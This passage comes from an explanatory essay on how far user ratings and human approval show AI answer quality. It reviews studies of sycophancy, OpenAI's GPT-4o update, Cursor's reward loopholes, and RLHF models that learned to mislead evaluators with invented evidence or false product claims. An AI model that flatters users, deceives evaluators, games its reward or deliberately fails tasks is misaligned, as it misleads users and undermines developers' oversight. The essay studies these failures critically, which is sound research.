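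But the tenant would like the answer to be yes. If they rate it, they will probably do so right after reading it, before withholding any rent. Most answers get no rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. They are therefore little evidence of how well the chatbot answers questions about tax.

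### What users see before they rate

Someone who asks for a short program can run it before rating it. A recipe could provide equally clear outcome feedback, but only if the user cooks it and then returns to the chat to rate it. Legal or medical advice is often a credence good, so its quality may never become clear to the user. A false date for a treaty usually has no consequences that the user would notice. Flattery makes the user feel good immediately, whether or not they deserved the praise.

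Developers can get closer to real results by recording what users do with an answer. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, turns users' behaviour into rewards for its model Composer and can release a retrained version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares how they respond. The retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints. If an edit stays in the code, that is moderate evidence that it works, but it may still contain a fault that nobody has noticed.

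Cursor's rewards had loopholes too. The company at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Both loopholes came from how the company converted behaviour into a score, not from users' misjudgments. Engineers noticed the problems and changed the reward.

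Ratings of conversations that went badly give a rough test of whether users mark down harm they can see. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to leave moral judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. These were a small minority, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average.

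Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending an ex-partner a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, but above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. We would expect this pattern if people penalise bad results only when they notice them. However, the classifiers used expressions of regret to identify the harmful actions, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also could not tell how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

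### Approval for agreement

Sycophancy includes flattering a user, accepting a mistaken assumption and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Human evaluators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose the more flattering answer only about half the time, but they had less at stake than someone hearing praise for their own plan. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies, both when they imagined a situation and when they chatted with an AI system.

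People also prefer sycophantic systems after trying alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. These choices are good evidence of which chatbot people enjoyed talking to. Those who chose the sycophantic one were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

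In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared user approval with accuracy by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. They told the accuracy-first persona to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate and remain respectful. They told one persona to be mildly sycophantic and another to be strongly so, and gave the default no special instructions. They ran all four on standard tests, then had 200 people discuss three debatable statements, such as the claim that a four-day working week should become the standard, each with one persona.

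| Persona | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Cleared both sides of the same dispute | Satisfaction compared with accuracy-first (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% | – |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.52 |

The personas did about equally well on neutral questions, so the instructions had not changed the model's knowledge. They differed when a simulated user kept arguing against the model's answer, and when the model was given an account of the same conflict from each party's point of view. The strongly sycophantic persona told both parties that they were not at fault in 62.7% of these pairs of accounts.

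Participants also rated the accuracy-first persona 0.78 points less respectful than the default and 0.52 points less trustworthy, though it still scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction. Making the default more sycophantic did not increase approval. The default may already have agreed with people as much as they wanted, since it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test where a neutral score would be 50%. But with about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small gain.

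The study did not test whether people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Nobody can look up whether a four-day week should become the standard, so participants had little opportunity to reward the persona for being right. The instructions also changed the persona's tone, so people may have objected to how the accuracy-first persona disagreed with them. If so, a more tactful version might close much of the gap.

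In a separate study, 198 people each drafted two emails, one of which might be a complaint about receiving cheaper headphones than they had ordered, and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. People who used the accuracy-first persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default, but an AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails. The emails may have been too easy to write for better criticism to matter.

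### When the result is visible but the cause is not

Seeing a bad result helps a user rate a chatbot only if the user realises that the chatbot contributed to it. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. The students had to repair two programs that learn to make predictions from data, such as whether a wine is good. The researchers had planted four errors in each.

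Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other, and the order varied. Both chatbots had information about the student's misconceptions. The sycophantic one had instructions to go along with them, while the corrective one generally pointed them out. When a question contained no misconception, the two performed similarly. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and could see its scores as they worked.

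With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49.3% of the improvement that a full repair would have brought. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 4.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, but a difference this large was very unlikely to arise by chance. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the program did not have, received code to solve it, and spent several turns trying to get that code to run.

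Students nevertheless gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Seven of the 24 noticed a difference related to agreement, five noticed something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed no difference. The students did sense that the program had improved more with the corrective chatbot. But some blamed themselves for the poorer result with the sycophantic chatbot, including one who thought they had asked it uninformed questions.

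A correction can even lower a chatbot's rating. Another student believed that a program was not overfitting (memorising its data instead of learning a general pattern). The corrective chatbot correctly said that it was. The student ignored this advice and later rated the chatbot as less reliable for having given it.

The study had only 24 students, so the similar ratings don't rule out a modest preference for the corrective chatbot. An ordinary chatbot is also unlikely to be as consistently agreeable or as well informed about a user's mistakes as these two were. Still, a developer with only the helpfulness ratings would have had little reason to choose the chatbot that worked.

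### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive a heart. They then trained versions of Meta's chatbot using this prediction alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, varied the prediction's weight between versions, and tested them on real users.

The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts, or about 1.28 per thousand messages instead of 1. Its score on the helpfulness reward model, which the researchers had trained on annotators' preferences, fell by 16%. A version with a lower weight received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness. The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which seems inconsistent with the 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

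The chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye more often. In the version with the highest weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes repeated its farewells to users who were still typing. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, because people often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

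### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public problem with user approval in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

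The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, together with changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of the update without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

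User approval also helped the update pass its review. OpenAI's automatic behaviour tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The company had therefore used similar evidence to train the model and to check it. If users tend to reward agreement, both steps will favour a more agreeable model, and the check will not reveal the problem.

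A/B tests can also mislead because users change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can score better by leading people to send it prompts it handles well, even if it answers no individual prompt better than before. Suppose a new chatbot is so warm that people start telling it about their day instead of asking about their pensions. Its approval could rise without its pension advice improving. Conversely, a test can miss a real improvement if users have not yet discovered what a new model can do.

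OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to check models for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI also changed the training by scoring the model's replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These improvements are large, but they may be somewhat overstated if OpenAI measured sycophancy in much the same way for testing as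 for training.

Some users missed GPT-4o after the upgrade. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Platformer that the company had expected nearly everyone to welcome the new model and had not considered how attached some people were to the old one. He thought only a very small share of users had such intense relationships with a model.

### What complaints add

Users can also supply information that an AI system lacks. For example, a user who runs a program and reports an error message has seen something the model may not have predicted. Earlier research had found such feedback too noisy to be of much use. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much it helps.

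The experiment began with 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and good answers from a strong model. Another AI model then made four faulty versions of each answer, for example by swapping one software library for another or leaving out a vital detail. One omission changed an instruction to delete inactive accounts into one to delete every account. The same model wrote a simulated user's complaint at three levels of detail. That model and a smaller one then each tried to improve the faulty answers with and without a complaint, and an AI judge checked whether they had fixed the fault.

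| What the simulated user said | Faults fixed by the larger model | Faults fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The researchers tested the two less detailed kinds of complaint on a smaller sample, so small differences between rows may not be reliable. Overall, though, more specific complaints clearly helped more, and the smaller model, which found fewer faults by itself, benefited most.

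The pattern was similar for 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. The larger model resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time when shown the complaint and 70% when not, while the smaller model resolved it 53% and 26% of the time, respectively. These figures are less certain because human checkers agreed only weakly with the AI judge on whether a revision had resolved a real complaint (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the artificial faults).

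Comparing whole answers often hid this benefit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which revision was better. For the artificial faults, the judge chose the repaired answer 54.6% of the time when the larger model had written the revisions and 80.9% when the smaller one had. For real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. The remaining cases include ties as well as votes for the faulty answer.

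The paper's title goes too far in saying that language models cannot detect this signal. The judge could evidently recognise these faults when little else differed, since it chose the original answer over its faulty version at least 96.6% of the time. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, and the researchers think these distracted the judge from the remaining fault.

The simulated complaints were also nearly always right, because they came from the model that had introduced the fault, whereas real users may complain about a correct answer. A complaint improves an answer only if it is right or if the system checks before changing anything. For the real conversations, a revision counted as a success if it did what the user had asked, so a model that gave in to a mistaken user could have scored well. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the default persona's accuracy was only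 59.6% after a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers.

Some complaints apply only to the person who makes them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may want meat. An AI filter judged that only 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The researchers also left out positive feedback, so their results don't show whether a thumbs-up is reliable.

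### Which signals are evidence of quality

A specific complaint that someone can check is the best evidence that users routinely provide. If a user writes "This uses the wrong library," a developer can test whether that is true. A thumbs-down gives no reason, but OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong. The problem may be that the chatbot told the user something unwelcome, so a developer should look at the conversation before training on the rating.

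A thumbs-up is reasonable evidence of correctness if the user has already seen the answer work, as with a program that now runs. For advice, facts and comments on the user's own ideas, it mainly shows that the user liked the reply. That is useful to know when the aim is to entertain or comfort someone.

A missing reaction is much weaker evidence. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as a negative example, although nearly all messages lack one. They also found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

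Long-term measures avoid some of the problems of rating an answer on the spot. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. But whether users come back is a poor measure of whether an answer helped them. At Meta, users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week, while the same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. People may return because the chatbot solved their problem or because they enjoy talking to it. The tenant who enjoyed hearing that they could stop paying rent may well use the chatbot again before receiving an eviction notice.

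## What happens to a system trained on mistaken approval?

A tenant who rates a wrong answer highly makes one mistake, but training on thousands of such ratings changes the answers everyone gets, including people who would have noticed the error. The fifth prediction is that this kind of training will make once-valid cues misleading, because the system learns to produce whatever evaluators take as a sign of quality. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case from 2017, in which a robot claw won approval by moving between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

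### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a share $p$ of a system's outputs is correct, and evaluators approve correct outputs at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$. The share they approve overall is:

$$\text{approval} = pa + (1-p)b$$

If half of a system's outputs are correct, and evaluators approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, they approve 65% overall. If training then makes wrong outputs more convincing, so that evaluators approve 70% of them, while the share of correct outputs falls to 40%, overall approval rises to 78%. A developer who tracked only approval would see a 13-point improvement, although accuracy had fallen by 10 points.

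Replacing a wrong output with a correct one raises the chance of approval from $b$ to $a$, so the reward for being correct is $a - b$, which is 0.5 at the start of the example. At that point, making another 10% of outputs correct would raise approval by 5 points, and so would making wrong outputs persuasive enough that evaluators are 10 points more likely to approve them. After the change, the same gain in accuracy would raise approval by only 2 points, while the same gain in persuasiveness would raise it by 6.

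The reward for correctness is therefore smallest on the tasks that evaluators judge least accurately. When evaluators see a program fail an automatic check, few approve it, so $a - b$ is large. In the medical experiment described earlier, $a - b$ was only 0.08, so a system trained on those lay verdicts would gain very little by being right.

### Random errors slow learning, shared errors redirect it

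Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled mathematically how errors in verdicts affect training. The direction of learning in their model depends on the sign of $a - b$, which statisticians call Youden's index. When the index is positive, wrong outputs gradually disappear, and errors only slow this down. When it is zero, the system learns nothing, and when it is negative, wrong outputs take over. They then trained a small language model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the verdicts. As they had predicted, its accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

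Random errors need not stop training from favoring correct answers. Suppose evaluators approve 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If carelessness then flips one verdict in five at random, the approval rates become 74% and 32%. A correct answer's average reward advantage falls from 0.70 to 0.42 but remains positive.

However, the model assumes that evaluators are equally likely to approve any wrong answer, which is false when they share errors. Suppose that 50% of a system's answers are correct, 40% contain obvious mistakes and 10% contain polished mistakes. Suppose also that evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers, 20% of those with obvious mistakes and 95% of those with polished mistakes. They then approve 35% of wrong answers overall, so $a - b$ is 0.55, well above zero. But they approve answers with polished mistakes slightly more often than correct ones.

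A standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the starting share of each kind of answer by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Here $r$ is the reward (in this example, the approval rate), and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original system.

| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Correct answers | Obvious mistakes | Polished mistakes | Approval |
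|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 75% | Under 0.1% | 25% | 91% |
| 50 | 29% | Almost none | 71% | 94% |

Moderate training removes the obvious mistakes and makes the system more accurate. Stronger training then replaces correct answers with polished mistakes, while approval keeps rising. Removing the evaluators' random errors would not help, because polished mistakes would still have the highest approval rate. Developers usually limit $\beta$, so a real system may never reach the last row. But they can't tell from approval alone when accuracy has started to fall.

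In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the same formula to prove that training makes an unwanted behaviour more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than answers that don't. Biases that evaluators share can create this difference, and training then amplifies the behaviour. The proof also suggests that moderate training has little to amplify if the original system almost never makes polished mistakes.

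The kind of error matters too. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) argues that approving failed work is especially harmful because it reinforces the wrong behaviour, while rejecting good work mainly slows learning. In Rad and colleagues' model, both errors reduce $a - b$ equally. But if evaluators reliably approve one kind of failure, the system can learn to repeat it.

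#### Damage that accuracy tests miss

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how wrong labels affect reward models by swapping some labels in a public preference dataset. Swapping a random 16% of labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so the usual accuracy test barely detected the damage.

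Wu then reversed 30% of the labels in two ways. Reversing the clearest choices preserved most of the signal, but reversing the closest ones nearly eliminated it. Evaluators probably make more mistakes on close choices, so real errors may do more damage than tests with random errors suggest.

Wu swapped half of the labels at random, which removed all information about which answer people preferred. The reward model trained on them still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.16 for the original labels. Wu then used this model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. Judged by a reward model trained on the original labels, its picks were no better than random. But its own scores rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

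### Reward for length

Length is the best-studied example of a slight preference that grows in training. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reported that the longer answer had won 55.7% of comparisons in a dataset of human judgements of answers to general questions, 59.6% in one based on upvotes on technical forums, and 63.1% in one generated automatically. The preference in the human judgements was weak, since even if the evaluators had cared only about length, the Bradley-Terry formula would put the longer answer just 0.23 points ahead.

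RLHF on the human judgements lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). Among answers of similar length, the reward was hardly higher after training than before. This improvement accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward, and nearly all the rest came from longer answers. On the forum data, improvement at similar length accounted for 53% of the gain, perhaps because technical answers need qualities other than length or because those answers were already near the length limit.

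Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. For the general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting system to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the one trained with normal RLHF. The judges may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original system produced even longer text and won only 48% of the time.

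Newer reward models seem to be biased towards concise answers instead of wordy ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct solution to school maths problems. An older model picked it 83.7% of the time when it was wordy, but 49.5% when it was concise. All four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One scored 81.2% on concise solutions and 56.2% on wordy ones. Developers may have overcorrected for the earlier bias, though these figures can't show why the preference changed.

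*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can also strengthen others. It cites a study in which two methods of reducing the influence of answer length made reward models less accurate overall. On questions where people wanted a longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

### Do people become worse at judging the system?

Training may also make mistakes harder to see, which would be more serious than making answers longer, since readers can see length. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which were which.

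In the reading task, a system chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

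The researchers trained the reading system in two ways, each with a different reward model. One model imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other learned from general preferences on the public site now called Arena. For programs, they rewarded the system for passing the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program.

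| Measure | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The systems themselves became hardly any more accurate. With the specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Because about half of the system's answers were correct, $a - b$ is about 1 minus twice the error rate. $a - b$ fell from about 0.14 to −0.17, so a developer who continued training on the evaluators' verdicts would probably have rewarded wrong answers more than right ones.

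Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Reading evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, while the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people can't have caused it either, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF.

The later arguments were more consistent and used more convincing evidence, some of it invented. One evaluator cited an argument's made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research as a reason to agree with it. Some wrong programs passed every test evaluators wrote for them. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while an earlier program whose fault was easier to find passed 58.3%. In these examples, passing a few simple tests had become a poor guide to whether a program worked,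 as the fifth prediction would suggest.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions of both systems by rewarding outputs that were actually correct. These versions became more accurate and misled people much less often, so the rewards seem to be the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing passages

Two years later, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training software cut them to fewer than 500 before the system received them. GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the shortened passages. The reward models did not receive the passages at all.

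When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the system learned to choose A almost every time or B almost every time. It could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model had little basis for recognising it. In the earlier formula, $a - b$ was probably close to zero, so the system could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward rose with it.

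To test how much the passages mattered, they kept the newer model and the other changes but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from having the passages. In their repeat of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not. Some of the original result may therefore have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

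Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. They did not retrain the programming system, so the size of this effect is unknown. The reward for this task did at least depend partly on whether the programs worked.

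The critique is also limited, because it repeated only one of the three settings and did not test any people. The improved system still got 28% of its answers wrong, and training may have made those wrong answers more convincing. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

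The original authors replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because people who are short of time can't check a long passage either and training software often cuts text short. That is true of some real supervision, but their own evaluators could search the passage for a quotation, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate. The paper also presented its methods as standard practice, but few developers would knowingly train a system to answer questions about text it can't see.

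The evaluators' error rates are still valid, because people did misjudge those outputs, whatever caused the system to produce them. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It mainly shows what can happen when neither the system nor its reward model has the information needed to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

### Tests where the system has the facts

A later experiment avoided this problem by giving the system the facts and hiding them from the people it advised. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people each used a chatbot to shop for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had information about the products' features, but the shoppers had to ask for it. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave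 a second rating.

The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase had revealed some of the consequences. A language model supplied the ratings for both.

| Ratings used in training | Shoppers' first rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | Benefit to shopper (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
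| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A benefit of −1 means the shopper bought something unsuitable, and 0 means they bought nothing. Shoppers' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that gave better advice.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how training on immediate satisfaction changed the chatbot's claims. When its information showed that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the share of cases in which it claimed the product had the feature rose from 11.8% before this training to 67.9% after. When the product did have the feature, that share rose from 87.5% to 97.8%.

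These figures directly support the fifth prediction. If half of the products had the feature, a "yes" from the chatbot would have been right 88% of the time before training and only 59% afterwards. Shoppers could reasonably have trusted a "yes" before training, but trusting it afterwards would often have led them to buy the wrong product. Today's assistants may not change by the same amount, because the researchers trained small models on a narrow task with simulated ratings.

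Much larger tests with people have studied persuasion, which is related to approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people. Additional training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different prompts increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made their claims less accurate. The study does not show how often ordinary training on approval has this effect, because the researchers trained some of the models specifically to persuade.

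Rewarding only correct answers avoids teaching a system to win approval for wrong ones, but it can make the system's work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model to solve school maths problems by rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became highly accurate, but people with limited time had more difficulty checking its solutions. Few such tests with people exist, and a follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), left them for future work. A developer who can reward correctness directly may therefore get a more accurate system whose remaining mistakes are harder for lay evaluators to find.

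## Can a task be changed so that lay evaluators can judge it?

Researchers can isolate the effect of feedback by giving it to some people at random and withholding it from others, which comparing professions can't do. The sixth prediction is that outcome feedback, or splitting a judgement into smaller ones, will make evaluators more accurate if the task has valid cues and parts that lay people can check.

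### Learning to recognise AI writing

Telling AI writing from human writing is a good task for such an experiment, because the researchers know who wrote each text and most people start with little skill. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts, half of them written by AI. People were right about 59% of the time and hardly improved as they went on. Two automatic detectors reached 88%, so the texts must have contained valid cues that most people missed.

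Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, tested whether feedback helps people find such cues. They showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants chose the human passage and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A randomly chosen group learned the answer after every pair, while the other group saw its results only at the end.

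People who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% from each pair to the next, while the other group did not improve. Feedback was assigned at random, so this is good evidence that it caused the improvement.

Average confidence was almost the same with feedback (4.2) and without it (4.3). But when participants were most confident, those with feedback were usually right, while those without it were right less than half the time. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one. Feedback weakened this mistaken belief but did not remove it.

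The gain was moderate, since people with feedback were still wrong about a third of the time. The experiment also covered only one AI model in one sitting. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study in which immediate feedback made no difference. Explaining the cues in advance may help even less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

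#### How good can people get?

Some people become very good at telling AI-written articles from human-written ones. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired five people who often used language models for writing and editing. The five received no training or feedback during the study, but their majority verdict was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles. Four other people, who rarely or never used AI for writing, did no better than guessing. They flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, and their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5.

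The five had probably learned from a kind of feedback before the study began, because someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts every day knows which sentences ChatGPT wrote. Using AI often is not enough by itself, since the frequent users in the Czech experiment did no better than the other participants.

Russell and colleagues found one excellent judge and then recruited four people with similar backgrounds, so their result shows what some people can achieve, not what is typical. But those five are not unique, since 19 annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) averaged 87.6% accuracy across texts in nine languages.

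Such a skill can also stop working. One of the five relied heavily on informal language as a sign of a human author, and caught 86.7% of GPT-4o's articles but only 16.7% of those from o1-pro, a newer model, and none when the researchers had told o1-pro to make its writing more human. Evaluators may therefore need new feedback whenever developers release a new model.

Long sessions can undo some of the benefit of practice. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judging news became more accurate over the first 15 to 20 items but less accurate after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake".

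#### Feedback in paid annotation work

Researchers can immediately tell evaluators whether they correctly judged who wrote a text, because the researchers already know. To give the same feedback on legal answers, a developer would first have to pay lawyers for gold labels. In practice, paid annotators mostly get comments from the people who set the task. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving such comments at IBM over about a year.

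Two groups of annotators wrote long conversations for testing chatbots that answer from documents. Seven annotators worked inside IBM and could message the researchers directly. Forty worked for an outside firm and received all instructions and comments through an intermediary. Reviewers accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's. The outside firm had already rejected 309 of 800 conversations in its own checks, so the difference before those checks was probably larger.

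This was not a controlled experiment. The internal annotators had more experience, did the reviewing themselves, and were paid by the hour, while the others were paid only for accepted conversations. The internal annotators spent about twice as long on each conversation. Direct feedback may have encouraged that care, but the hourly wage may have too.

The study suggests that practice without direct contact can leave misunderstandings in place. In a later survey, three of the ten external annotators who had written more than 100 conversations still described the steps in the wrong order. The researchers' comments could correct such mistakes because they had designed the task. Their comments would help less with a question of fact that they might get wrong themselves.

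### Splitting a judgement into parts

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that splits each sentence into separate claims, checks them one by one, and counts the sentence as accurate only if every claim is accurate. A person can check a sentence the same way.

The sentence "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C" contains two claims: that strawberries contain vitamin C, and that they supply a significant part of what a person needs each day. Anyone can confirm the first claim from a reference work, but checking the second requires comparing two numbers. In an example of the fact-checker's output, one source gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, and another gives the vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. That is 147% of the daily requirement, so the second claim seems right.

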